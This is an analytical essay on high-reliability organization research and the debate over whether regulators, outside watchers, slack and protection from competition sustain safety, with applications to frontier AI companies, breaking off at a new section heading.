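# External conditions that sustain high reliability and their absence in the AI industry

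## High-reliability organizations and the conditions around them

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology at high capacity with almost no serious failures. The usual examples are air traffic control, aircraft carrier flight decks, and some nuclear power plants. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organizations in the mid-1980s, and most people now know their work as a list of good habits, such as reporting mistakes, distrusting easy explanations, and letting the person who knows most decide. The original studies also described conditions that managers cannot adopt as habits. These organizations had people and money to spare, a public that dreaded their failures, authorities that could stop them from operating, and little or no competition. How much their reliability depended on these conditions is still disputed, and the answer matters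 for judging whether companies building artificial intelligence (AI) can be expected to operate as reliably.

### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started the Berkeley project on high-reliability organizations, and the organizational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* traces the project to a series of disasters in which both the organization and the engineering seemed to be at fault, such as the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued that some complex technologies will produce accidents sooner or later, whatever their operators do. The Berkeley group looked for organizations that should have failed by that reasoning but had not.

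They settled on the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, two Navy aircraft carriers (USS Enterprise and USS Carl Vinson) and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Accounts differ slightly on where in the utility they began. Roberts names its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as one of the three original sites, while Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, says the group started with the grid and power generation departments and added the plant later. The group's own early report, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), supports Bourrier's account by giving grid management as the third case. The group opened the project with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations found that they faced much the same problems. After that, the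 researchers mostly watched people work, at sea and on shore, because they did not yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

The records they found were very good. In the project's best-known paper, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini report five years without a midair collision between aircraft under positive control, meaning that controllers were directing both aircraft. A collision with a private plane flying outside the system would not count.

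Aircraft carriers use cables to stop landing jets, and for each landing the crew must set the cables' four separate engines to suit the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in to catch a wrong setting. By April 1987, the Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel guessed that six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet over twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues used that guess to estimate an error rate of about one in a million. The personnel were relying on memory, since the Navy kept no record of errors that somebody caught in time.

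This research doesn't test what makes an organization reliable. The group chose its cases because they already looked reliable, and Roberts concedes that most later research has done the same. Without unreliable organizations for comparison, any trait the sites shared could be the cause, whether a crew habit or a generous budget. The researchers also studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. Their cases included Pacific Gas and Electric's grid and nuclear operators, yet Roberts counts the explosion of the same company's gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, among the notable failures of reliability.

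### Fear, money and protection

La Porte and Consolini describe three ways in which these organizations differ from ordinary ones. Their technology is tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone has much time to step in. The public fears their failures, which creates outside pressure for reliability. Their resources had also been abundant, at least "until recently".

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) dispute the claim about technology, arguing that the systems in which the Berkeley researchers saw backups prevent accidents were loosely coupled (cited in Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019, *HRO and RE*). Air traffic control offers some support for this objection. Rochlin and colleagues themselves note that civil controllers stay well within the limits of what is possible, following fixed rules such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. That distance gives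 controllers time to correct a mistake. If the critics are right, the controllers had used spare capacity to loosen a system that would otherwise have been tightly coupled, and abundant resources would explain even more of the safety record than La Porte and Consolini suggested.

Public fear is part of how high-reliability organizations were defined. Several of the six criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993, and that Roberts reproduces, concern people outside the organization. The organization must stay reliable or lose its permission to operate. It must also deliver the service the public expects, so it cannot make itself safer by doing less. If either safety or service slips, somebody will notice and complain almost at once. Another criterion, which Roberts credits to La Porte and Consolini, is a reluctance to learn the main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will be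 the last trial. Bourrier goes further than Roberts. In her view, a high-reliability organization was originally one on which society had imposed a norm of failure-free operation, and running something dangerous was not enough to qualify. The research group never counted NASA as one. On this reading, an organization needs outside pressure as well as its own resolve to become highly reliable.

Some of the pressure on companies to be reliable comes from regulators, and some comes from watchers, who are people outside the company and its regulator who scrutinize the company, such as journalists, unions, auditors and researchers. In some industries, watchers include intervenors, citizens or groups with a legal right to take part in a regulator's proceeding. Diablo Canyon drew plenty of outside attention. Roberts describes a plant involved in local politics and in its owner's dealings with the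 state utilities commission, and La Porte later studied how its staff worked with their regulators.

Slack is staff, time, money or equipment beyond what normal output needs. It is held inside the organization, but outsiders usually have to pay for it or at least accept the cost. Rochlin and colleagues found a good deal of it even on the crowded carriers. Some units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over another's tasks, officers knew several jobs besides their own, and some people in the combat center were "just watching". This looks like waste to anyone seeking savings, and the researchers identify the pursuit of "efficiency" as a threat to such backups.

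The researchers also saw what happened when the Navy, to save money, cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the training period before a deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. They managed it, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew were openly unhappy with their own performance. This was one ship, and the researchers judged the risks by eye, but it is a rare example in the early fieldwork of what happens when support is reduced. A strong culture can also hide a lack of support. According to the report, the Navy's "can-do" spirit meant that officers hated to say they were not ready until things had gone badly wrong.

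La Porte and Consolini remark that high-reliability organizations are mostly in the public sector. The Navy and the Federal Aviation Administration get their budgets from Congress and have no competitors. Pacific Gas and Electric is a private company, but in the 1980s it sold electricity as a monopoly, at prices that a state commission approved. Air traffic controllers could space aircraft generously, and grid operators could keep a spare generator running, without losing customers to a cheaper competitor.

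Economic regulation controls prices, routes or entry to a market, while safety regulation controls how a company handles the hazard itself, through licences, design standards and inspections. Diablo Canyon was subject to both, since the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed its reactors and the California Public Utilities Commission controlled what customers paid. In aviation, safety regulation began sixty years before the Berkeley group began its research, with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which, as Roberts notes, provided for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots.

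When people say that a country "deregulated" its airlines, they usually mean economic deregulation, in which the government abolishes economic regulation but keeps the safety rules. This may still affect safety, because a company fighting for market share may not be able to afford the slack that a company with captive customers and prices that cover its costs can. Slack, regulators, watchers and insulation from competition are the outside supports, the conditions around an organization that help it stay reliable.

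### The five principles

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how people treat hazards when no one is checking. The Berkeley researchers found plenty of it. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck may, and in some circumstances must, halt flight operations without asking a superior, and the Navy does not punish him if he is wrong. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, summarize other early findings that people reported errors unusually often and got credit for it, and that under pressure, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant experience, regardless of formal rank. Rochlin described the culture as a shared belief that operations can go on safely, which people maintain by remembering near misses and expecting more surprises.

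Weick built on this side of the work. Haavik and colleagues speak of a "Michigan school" around him, interested above all in how teams make sense of a critical situation. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a colleague at the University of Michigan, made five principles popular:

- Preoccupation with failure: treat any small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify: look for evidence against the obvious explanation.
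- Sensitivity to operations: keep track of what is happening on the front line from minute to minute.
- Commitment to resilience: build the skills to contain errors that nobody foresaw and to recover from them.
- Deference to expertise: in trouble, let the person who knows most take the lead, whatever their rank.

This is sensible advice, and it fits what the Berkeley group saw. But in *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe write for managers of ordinary companies in the wake of Enron's collapse, and they offer the principles as a way to cope with a "highly competitive environment". Their article does not mention regulators or a fearful public, and it treats competition as a given. The closest they come to recommending slack is a suggestion to build "excess capability" by rotating jobs and adding skills, which a company could try without hiring anyone.

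The longer version also overlooks external conditions, even where the facts suggest they mattered. The 2007 book, also called *Managing the Unexpected*, opens with the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000, when a burn planned for 300 acres in New Mexico escaped and did $1 billion of damage. At three in the morning, the man in charge of the burn asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request and had to wait for a supervisor. Officials then argued over who would pay, and the crew arrived eight hours after the first call. The book discusses the refusal under preoccupation with failure, as one of several weak signals that needed a stronger response. But the man in charge had noticed the problem and asked for help, then phoned everyone he could think of. He lacked a spare crew and the authority to summon it.

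The five principles spread well beyond aircraft carriers. *High-Reliability Health Care*, which looks for lessons for hospitals, calls Weick and Sutcliffe's account the "most compelling depiction" of how these organizations stay safe. Bourrier complains that "high reliability" has turned from a research category into a marketing label, and that many who use it have forgotten the institutional environment in the original definition. She also observes that industry and regulators have always preferred to talk about "culture" when some organizations outperform others. Rochlin had anticipated problems with the term and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better name, because "high reliability" sounds like a fixed standard that an organization has already met.

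Dekker and colleagues report that by 1996 La Porte had concluded that the traits his group found were not ready for other organizations to copy, and that they might be necessary but not sufficient. If so, a company could adopt all five principles in good faith and still not become highly reliable. Researchers have been slow to work out what else it would need. Some thirty years after the project began, in the collection that Roberts introduces, Paul Schulman and Emery Roe still list public dread and regulation as critical factors that too few people have studied.

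### Where AI companies come in

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. A framework might require tighter security for a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon before anyone outside the company can use it. Each company writes its own policy and judges its own models against it, so a good deal depends on how its staff behave when a test result is ambiguous and a rival is about to release something better. This is why people invoke the idea of a safety culture.

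The Berkeley sites did not have to compete for customers, but AI companies do. The AI industry is too young for its own record to show whether these companies can keep a culture of reliability while they race one another without the outside supports that air traffic controllers and carrier crews had, or whether proposals that rest on culture need binding law behind them. Nuclear plants, air traffic control, airlines, railways and electricity have longer records, and some of these industries lost part of their protection from competition over that time.

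## The view that outside support makes reliability possible

Todd La Porte wrote in a chapter for a NASA volume on the history of spaceflight (2006) that extreme reliability takes unusually close cooperation and costs more than ordinary work, so it is "difficult to sustain in the absence of external reinforcement". The chapter covers much of the same ground as his 1996 article on high-reliability organizations, subtitled "Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk". His Berkeley colleagues Gene Rochlin and Paul Schulman held similar views. Rochlin stressed that these organizations manage their technology in "a critical and unforgiving social and political environment" (quoted in Bourrier 2011).

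### La Porte's list

Most of the traits La Porte lists are internal, such as technical skill, spare capacity and rewards for reporting errors. He adds three outside conditions: people who watch the organization, channels that let them see inside it, and good information about how it is performing.

La Porte uses the word "watchers" broadly. Some are parent organizations, such as a utility's corporate headquarters or a higher military command. The nuclear industry also has its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other watchers include regulators, members of Congress, pilots who depend on air traffic control, local governments and intervenors. He also mentions former employees, whom operators and outsiders both tend to respect because they know the work.

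La Porte puts more weight on how watchers help managers justify spending on reliability than on how they catch mistakes. He argues that "aggressive, knowledgeable" watchers make it more likely that headquarters and regulators will see the cost of reliability as legitimate and agree to bear it. They also make it easier to introduce unwelcome measures, such as random drug tests. A plant manager who wants a second backup pump has a stronger case if the regulator and many local residents would be angry to learn that the plant had only one.

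Some of these channels are permanent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two or three resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, with nearly complete access to the plant's information and review meetings. Military liaison officers work full time in air traffic control centers. On aircraft carriers, nuclear engineering officers must report problems at once to both the captain and a headquarters office in Washington, so the captain cannot withhold bad news. Other outsiders visit temporarily, like the federal inspectors who watch a plant and the surrounding authorities spend a day rehearsing their response to an accident that could force a regional evacuation.

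Access is of little use without good data, so La Porte also wants watchers to have "full, credible, and current information", including annual evaluations, hazard statistics and early signs of trouble.

The three outside conditions in the later chapter all concern scrutiny. None is protection from competition, although La Porte and Consolini had noticed that most of these organizations were public. Slack is one of the internal traits, though La Porte thinks that wide agreement about how serious a failure would be helps to secure the money for slack.

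### Why insiders may not manage it alone

La Porte never sets out his reasoning as a chain, but the pieces are there, and together they run roughly like this:

1. Staying reliable takes money and effort every day.
2. When it works, nothing happens, so after enough quiet years the money looks wasted.
3. Managers earn rewards for output they can show this year, while the accident may come after they have left.
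4. So somebody outside the production line has to keep the cost of failure in view.

La Porte observes that in routine times safety officially takes priority, but people find it harder to stay watchful. In the same NASA volume, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how a run of successful shuttle flights helped to justify cuts in NASA's safety staff. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of drift more generally.

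La Porte also complains that organizations judge people over short periods that match business and legislative cycles. He has public agencies mainly in mind, but he thinks the point applies almost as much to American companies, which have strong incentives to take gains now and put off costs. Where harm may not appear for decades, as with nuclear materials, he says that regulators and public groups must apply pressure. He would give those groups money and a formal role, so that they make demands if the next generation of leaders loses interest. Ideally, laws would back the arrangement.

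The argument is weakest where it claims that only an outsider can do this job. An organization can pay some of its own people to look for trouble. La Porte's examples include the safety officer on a carrier, who reports directly to the captain, and rival internal teams that compete to find faults and report to different levels of management. The best defense of his argument is that whoever creates such a post can also cut it, and will be tempted to after enough quiet years, whereas a manager can't abolish a federal regulator. But regulators can grow complacent, and the legislators who fund them also think short-term, so outsiders need some reason to stay alert too.

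### How strong the claim is

Outside supports might be sufficient for reliability, meaning that every organization that has them is reliable. They might be necessary, meaning that no organization can be reliable without them, or they might only make reliability more likely.

La Porte does not claim that the external conditions are sufficient. He calls the culture of reliability the most important property because the others are hard to achieve without it, and he leaves open how far even his whole list would suffice over the long term. His 1996 remark that the group's findings might be "necessary but not sufficient" applied to the traits in general, including internal habits.

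His wording shifts on whether the supports are necessary. Knowledgeable watchers "increase the likelihood" of good practice, an abundance of them "seems crucial", and for hazards that last for generations they are required. A fair reading is that an organization might become highly reliable by its own efforts but would probably not stay that way for decades. Five years of high reliability at a company with no regulator would therefore do little to refute this view, though thirty would be strong evidence against it.

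The Berkeley cases cannot show whether outside support makes reliability possible, because all were chosen for looking reliable. Nearly every American nuclear plant, control center and aircraft carrier has a regulator or a higher command, and a public that dreads its failures, so any reliable ones that researchers picked would have these supports even if the supports made no difference. La Porte warns in a footnote that the findings rest mainly on a few cases from each of three types of organization, that these are not a systematic sample, and that no one knows what the full population of such organizations might be. Later work on California's grid operator, after the state opened its electricity market, comes closer to testing whether outside support matters.

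Because the definition included outside pressure, the group were bound to find such pressure around every case. Reliability could also bring outside support, since regulators and treasuries may treat organizations more favorably when they already perform well. Or a frightening technology could produce both reliability and outside pressure, by making the staff careful and the public nervous.

### Two plants with the same regulator

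*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) provides some evidence on what outside supports leave undecided. Bourrier studied the plants, which she calls A1 and A2, in 1992 and 1993, concentrating on scheduled outages, when a plant refuels and crews carry out hundreds of repairs and tests on a tight timetable. Both plants answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and had to follow written procedures to the letter. Staff at both knew that no set of procedures is ever complete, but the two plants handled this in nearly opposite ways.

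| Problem | Plant A1 | Plant A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating operators and maintenance crews | A planning center of almost 100 people mediates all year | A planning service of 37 people hosts the discussion, and the two groups bargain directly |
| Fixing a procedure that doesn't work | Only authorized engineers can change it, and they sit in the foremen's offices during outages | The foreman rewrites it with the crew, and senior managers must approve changes that affect safety equipment |
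| Preparing for the outage | Eighteen months of detailed planning, with no changes in the last four | A rough overall plan, longer working hours and quick access to top managers |
| Checking the work | Usually an outside contractor | A technician from the plant who volunteers for the week |

Managers at A1 discouraged even good ideas once the outage had begun, because a change could upset agreements that departments had spent months negotiating. At A2, management expected the people doing a job to help redesign it. A1 went against much of the popular advice about trusting the front line, yet Bourrier judged that both plants fitted the description of a high-reliability organization very well. She had earlier studied a French plant with an impressive safety record where management acknowledged workers' skills only tacitly.

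This gives the institutional view some support. If reliable plants can differ this much internally, no single set of working habits explains their reliability, and something they share is a more likely explanation. They shared a regulator that could punish them and an industry institute that set out to raise standards. The institute trained most of A2's workers in quality control, under a program agreed with the commission. But the plants also had similar technology, skilled staff and a conviction that safety came before the schedule. Both maintained slack too, A1 through planners and engineers on call and A2 through senior managers' time. Comparing two good plants under one regulator can't show how either would have done without it, but it does make it hard to argue that a regulator has to impose one way of organizing the work.

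### Perrow: some systems fail anyway

Charles Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. "The system caused the accident, not the operators", he wrote (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He thought that two properties together make a system prone to such accidents, and *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) explains both. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see. The other is tight coupling, which lets trouble spread fast, partly because steps must follow a fixed order, only one main route leads to the goal, and there is very little slack.

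When a system has both properties, several small failures can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow wrote that the resulting accidents "cannot be prevented." On this view, a generous safety budget may even do harm, because engineers often spend it on backups, and each backup adds parts that can interact in new ways.

If Perrow is right, outside supports are not sufficient, but La Porte never thought they were. Perrow's theory still allows well-supported organizations to have fewer accidents, even if they can't eliminate them. It also gives outsiders a role, because they can pay for slack, such as wide spacing between aircraft, that makes a system less tightly coupled. Roberto describes Scott Snook's study of a 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook argued that coupling can change with the situation,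 so an organization may be loosely coupled most of the time and become tightly coupled on rare occasions. That makes it more useful to have someone who insists on wide margins during quiet periods.

The accident record doesn't fit Perrow's scheme very well either. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Yet commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate, and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he places much lower, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred some systems' properties from a rough idea of how often they failed, which would make his argument partly circular.

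### Sagan: errors that nobody outside could see

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons, is harder for La Porte to answer. The forces that handled these weapons had ample money, no competitors and a hazard that everyone feared, yet Sagan found a series of alarming near misses. He also found that isolation, secrecy and politics could hide errors. A unit that admits to a near miss may embarrass its commanders and give its rivals an argument against it, while secrecy keeps outsiders from asking about the incident.

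So money and freedom from competition are not enough. The case counts less against La Porte's list, because the weapons forces lacked much of what is on it. Intervenors had no hearing at which to challenge them, and secrecy kept credible information from most outsiders. One could even take the book as evidence that La Porte was right to ask for both. But he also counts a higher military command as a watcher, and Sagan's findings make that look optimistic, since commanders who would share the blame for a mistake may also want to keep it quiet.

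Near misses are also hard to interpret. Leveson and colleagues remark that the same incidents can be read as extraordinary luck or as a robust system whose defenses held, and they complain that the debate offers no systematic way to decide. The problem affects the Berkeley cases as well. If the Navy had recorded its near misses, a historian as interested in them as Sagan might have written a less flattering account of the carriers.

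### What survives of each side

La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 in a comment titled "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier (2011), he denied that the Berkeley work competed with Perrow's and presented it as a follow-up. Perrow rejected this and suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. This is a reasonable worry about anyone who spends months at sea with a crew. But Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, mostly written after the event, which are poor evidence of how often the same people stopped something from going wrong.

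Perrow and Sagan are right that outside support does not guarantee reliability. La Porte's claim that organizations rarely stay highly reliable for decades without outside pressure is still plausible, but the Berkeley research did not test it. A test would need to follow organizations that lost some of their support, or compare them with similar ones that never had it. Sagan's evidence also gives a reason to consider each kind of support separately, because the weapons forces had plenty of money and no competitors, and neither made them open about their errors. La Porte's case is stronger for outsiders who have a right to see what the organization is doing and enough independence to object.

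## The view that a safety culture can hold without that support

Some writers on safety think any organization can learn reliable habits if its leaders want them badly enough. They accept that regulators and spare money help, but they put culture first. They argue that outside support achieves little where people don't care about safety, and that a company can start work on its culture without waiting for new laws.

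### Why culture might come first

Weick and Sutcliffe suggest that managers start by auditing the organization's habits, asking staff whether people investigate near misses and whether everyone agrees on what is most likely to go wrong. They then suggest small changes, such as having a team compare what it did in a crisis with what it had meant to do. Managers also restate their goals as mistakes that must not happen, and after a month without accident reports, they ask whether nothing went wrong or nobody spoke up. A manager could start all of this next week without a regulator's approval or a bigger budget.

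David Manheim's post *Safety culture for AI is important*, which summarizes a longer preprint, applies the argument to AI. Manheim thinks most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety. Fraudulent companies pass audits, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Where people do care, audits and standards help them do what they already wanted.

Culture also covers decisions that regulators never see. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, describes a mistake at OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model. The model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped the run. A colleague who routinely checked newly changed training runs might have caught this, but an inspector who visited twice a year would not have.

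Manheim thinks an AI safety culture will be hard to build. People in the field disagree about what the risks are. Most harms would be rare, delayed, and suffered by people outside the company, so staff don't get the regular reminders of danger that pilots and reactor operators get. Checklists and drills work best against hazards people already understand. AI companies also take many of their norms from universities, where few researchers worry about the possible consequences of their work, and from startups that prize speed. Manheim hopes that audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) can partly replace the missing routines, provided the industry's leaders really want them.

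Manheim contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where everyone knows that a safety problem will halt everything. This contrast is evidence for the importance of outside support, since regulators and frightened customers often force the halt.

AI safety researchers have had similar arguments on internet forums. Some want everyone with power at an AI company, including senior engineers, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties. They would make it one of the company's top three priorities, arguing that people rarely stick to a seventh priority when facing a deadline. Skeptics reply that carrier crews and plant operators repeat much the same task and soon find out when they have done it badly, which is seldom true of AI research. If a company adopts routines that don't fit the work, its staff may learn to ignore them.

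### Disasters without competitors

*Organizational Risks* also argues that catastrophes happen even where competition is weak. The space race had largely faded by January 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke apart. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl plant, which had no competitors. In 1979, after poor maintenance and a failure to follow procedure, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. As a remedy, the paper proposes a strong safety culture, with committed leaders and staff who keep questioning whether conditions are safe.

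The examples do show that protection from market competition is not enough, as Sagan's work on nuclear weapons also showed. But organizations without competitors can still be in a hurry. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Politburo pushed for faster construction of nuclear plants and how the Soviet industry came to ignore design flaws. On the night of the accident, the operators at Chernobyl had put off a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories had the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. By then, the late shift was in charge of a reactor in a dangerous state that they did not recognize. *Organizational Risks* itself says that NASA had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* also cites the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea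 sooner.

Markets are only one source of pressure to produce more than is safe. The Soviet sites also lacked a free press or an independent regulator, so they had little of the outside scrutiny that La Porte asks for. None of these disasters shows that a good safety culture would have survived without that scrutiny. A more questioning operator at Chernobyl would still have had to refuse orders from people who answered to the Politburo.

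### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals are the best place to see whether the habits transfer, because many have adopted them deliberately, often on tight budgets and with several bodies overseeing them. Because of that oversight, they are a poorer guide to whether the habits would last without any.

The most encouraging result comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest integrated health system in the United States. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) compared 74 VHA hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. The training, drawn from aviation, taught surgeons, nurses and anesthetists to challenge one another over safety and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterward. Over the following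 year, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others.

Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training. Regional directors chose the training slots partly by how ready their hospitals were, so the keener hospitals may have gone first. The trained hospitals also started with more deaths, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups finished at 14, so some of the trained hospitals' larger fall may just be recovery from a bad year. The training probably did help, because the difference remained when Neily and colleagues matched hospitals with similar starting points, and each additional quarter in the program was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

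The program also had a good deal of support from above. After a few hospitals had volunteered, VHA headquarters made it compulsory, and La Porte counts a parent organization as a watcher. Hospitals closed their operating rooms for a day so that whole teams could attend, which required somebody to accept a day without surgery. Trainers made follow-up calls for a year afterwards.

The VHA later tried to turn whole hospitals into high-reliability organizations, beginning with a three-year pilot at the Truman medical center in Missouri. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) describes the pilot, in which leaders walked the wards every day, staff practiced in simulations, and managers learned to treat honest mistakes without blame. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton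 and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and ten others. Reports of less serious events at Truman rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm fell from 104 to 42. Deaths and permanent injuries did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues contradict this in their discussion, which lists Truman among the places where serious events fell.

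The national program gives a better comparison. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, followed 139 VHA facilities from 2019 to 2023. Eighteen joined the program in 2019, and the other 121 joined in 2020 and 2021. Scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points at the first 18 and 3.25 at the rest, and staff at the first 18 reported more safety events. Yet the two groups did not differ on deaths and permanent injuries, and less severe harm rose slightly at the first 18 while falling at the rest. These figures come from staff reports, so they can't distinguish an increase in harm from a greater willingness to report it. The comparison also weakened as the other hospitals joined the program.

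A network of 32 children's hospitals cut serious safety events by 32% between 2012 and 2015, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days, but the study had no comparison group. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 25 hospitals from the same network and found less serious harm in those with higher safety culture scores, as the culture-first view predicts. But hospitals with higher scores for leadership or for high-reliability practice overall did not do significantly better. One favorable result out of several is weak evidence when only 25 hospitals took part and all rated themselves at a single point in time.

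Without comparison hospitals, a large safety program in English hospitals would have received credit for improvements that were happening anyway. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) reports on nine hospitals that joined the program and nine similar ones that did not. Staff in the program became much better at measuring patients' vital signs, but staff at the other nine improved about as much. The one significant difference in the staff survey favored the hospitals outside the program. In an earlier phase, with four hospitals in the program and 18 outside it, only one of eleven changes in survey measures favored the program, according to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*.

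Clearly, hospitals can teach people to report more and to talk more openly about mistakes. The evidence that a general change of culture prevents the worst harm is much weaker. Serious events are rare, so a benefit would be hard to detect, but the clearest fall in deaths came after headquarters ordered a specific routine.

### How outsiders changed the hospitals

*The influence of environmental conditions on safety management in hospitals* (Alingh, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 48 managers and staff at five Dutch hospitals. Some of the interviews support the culture-first view. All five hospitals sometimes adopted a required procedure on paper without changing much on the wards. A nurse manager said everything was in order for an accreditation visit, but once the visitors had left, "everything collapses into a heap again". Staff with a strong personal drive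 to protect patients went further than the rules. One hospital found its infection rate was worse than other hospitals' and set itself stricter rules than any outsider required.

But that same hospital, the only one of the five with a high safety rating, owed part of its culture to a television program that had filmed its poor hygiene with a hidden camera. A nurse manager there called the episode terrible but said it caused "an enormous cultural change". Money also affected safety. Two other hospitals had given priority to their finances, and a board member at one said the board spent 90% of its time on money and budget cuts. Health insurers told hospitals that safety was important but bargained so hard over prices that little money was left to pay for it.

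Interviews at five hospitals suggest that safety culture is partly a product of outside conditions, so it is hard to treat culture as a substitute for those conditions. The interviews can't show how common any of this is.

### Founders, mission and hiring

A company's founders might supply the push that the television cameras gave the Dutch hospital. They can choose the first employees, give safety staff a say over releases, and turn down a profitable launch. Manheim points out that cultures are hard to change once they form, so early choices, good or bad, may last for a while.

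The job market gives employees some power. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI developers can choose where they work, and that they do move when they decide an employer is or isn't serious about safety. An AI company that ignored its safety staff could therefore lose people it badly needs. But researchers who are impatient with a pause can also leave for a faster rival.

It is much less clear how long this can last. If a company triples its staff in two years, at least two-thirds of its people will never have worked under the original norms. Founders also leave, or need money from investors who care less about the mission. A commenter on Manheim's post points to the rise and fall of safety culture in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, and that industry had a strong regulator throughout. Most of the hospital studies that tracked results over time covered three or four years.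 The VHA's program has lasted longer. *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives on Enabling High Reliability and Fostering a Just Culture* puts it in its sixth year, at 170 medical centers, but the VHA is a public body whose headquarters wants the program to continue. Founders can probably maintain a safety culture while they keep control and can afford to lose some business, but no one has shown that it would outlast them.

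### A culture is not something to install

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, caution those who hope to copy a safety culture, borrowing the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people think they are allowed to take, but somebody still has to take them. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but this will only work if the airline has already decided to accept a delay rather than risk a crash.

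The same goes for official critics. In experiments on teams, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew that the dissent was part of the procedure. Kroll and colleagues think critics need independence, access to information and real influence over decisions. Several engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but NASA and its contractor had no rule that such a warning would stop the launch.

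The same paper contains the best argument that a safety culture can hold without outside support. Large technology companies keep complicated, constantly changing services running with very few interruptions, using a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, the team holds back new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to explain themselves afterwards, and the culture discourages overruling it. Companies adopted the system while competing hard with one another, and no regulator had to design it.

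Kroll and colleagues say this worked because engineers persuaded their leaders to commit themselves before the pressure to launch arrived. An AI company could similarly decide in advance which test results will delay a release. Safety frameworks are partly an attempt at this, though companies can rewrite them. But a website outage is easy to count and loses the company money within minutes, while a dangerous AI model might cause no visible trouble for months, and the harm might fall mostly on people who aren't the company's customers. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and long run, the commitment has to come from outside, through regulation for example.

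## The view that profit can reward reliability

The web engineers whom Kroll and colleagues describe kept their services running without a regulator forcing them to, because an outage cost their employers money within minutes. Some economists apply the same reasoning to dangerous technology. An accident destroys equipment, stops production, drives customers away and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Even a company that cares only about money therefore has a reason to be safe, and competition may strengthen that reason, since customers can leave a careless company for a careful one.

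### How much safety a company would buy

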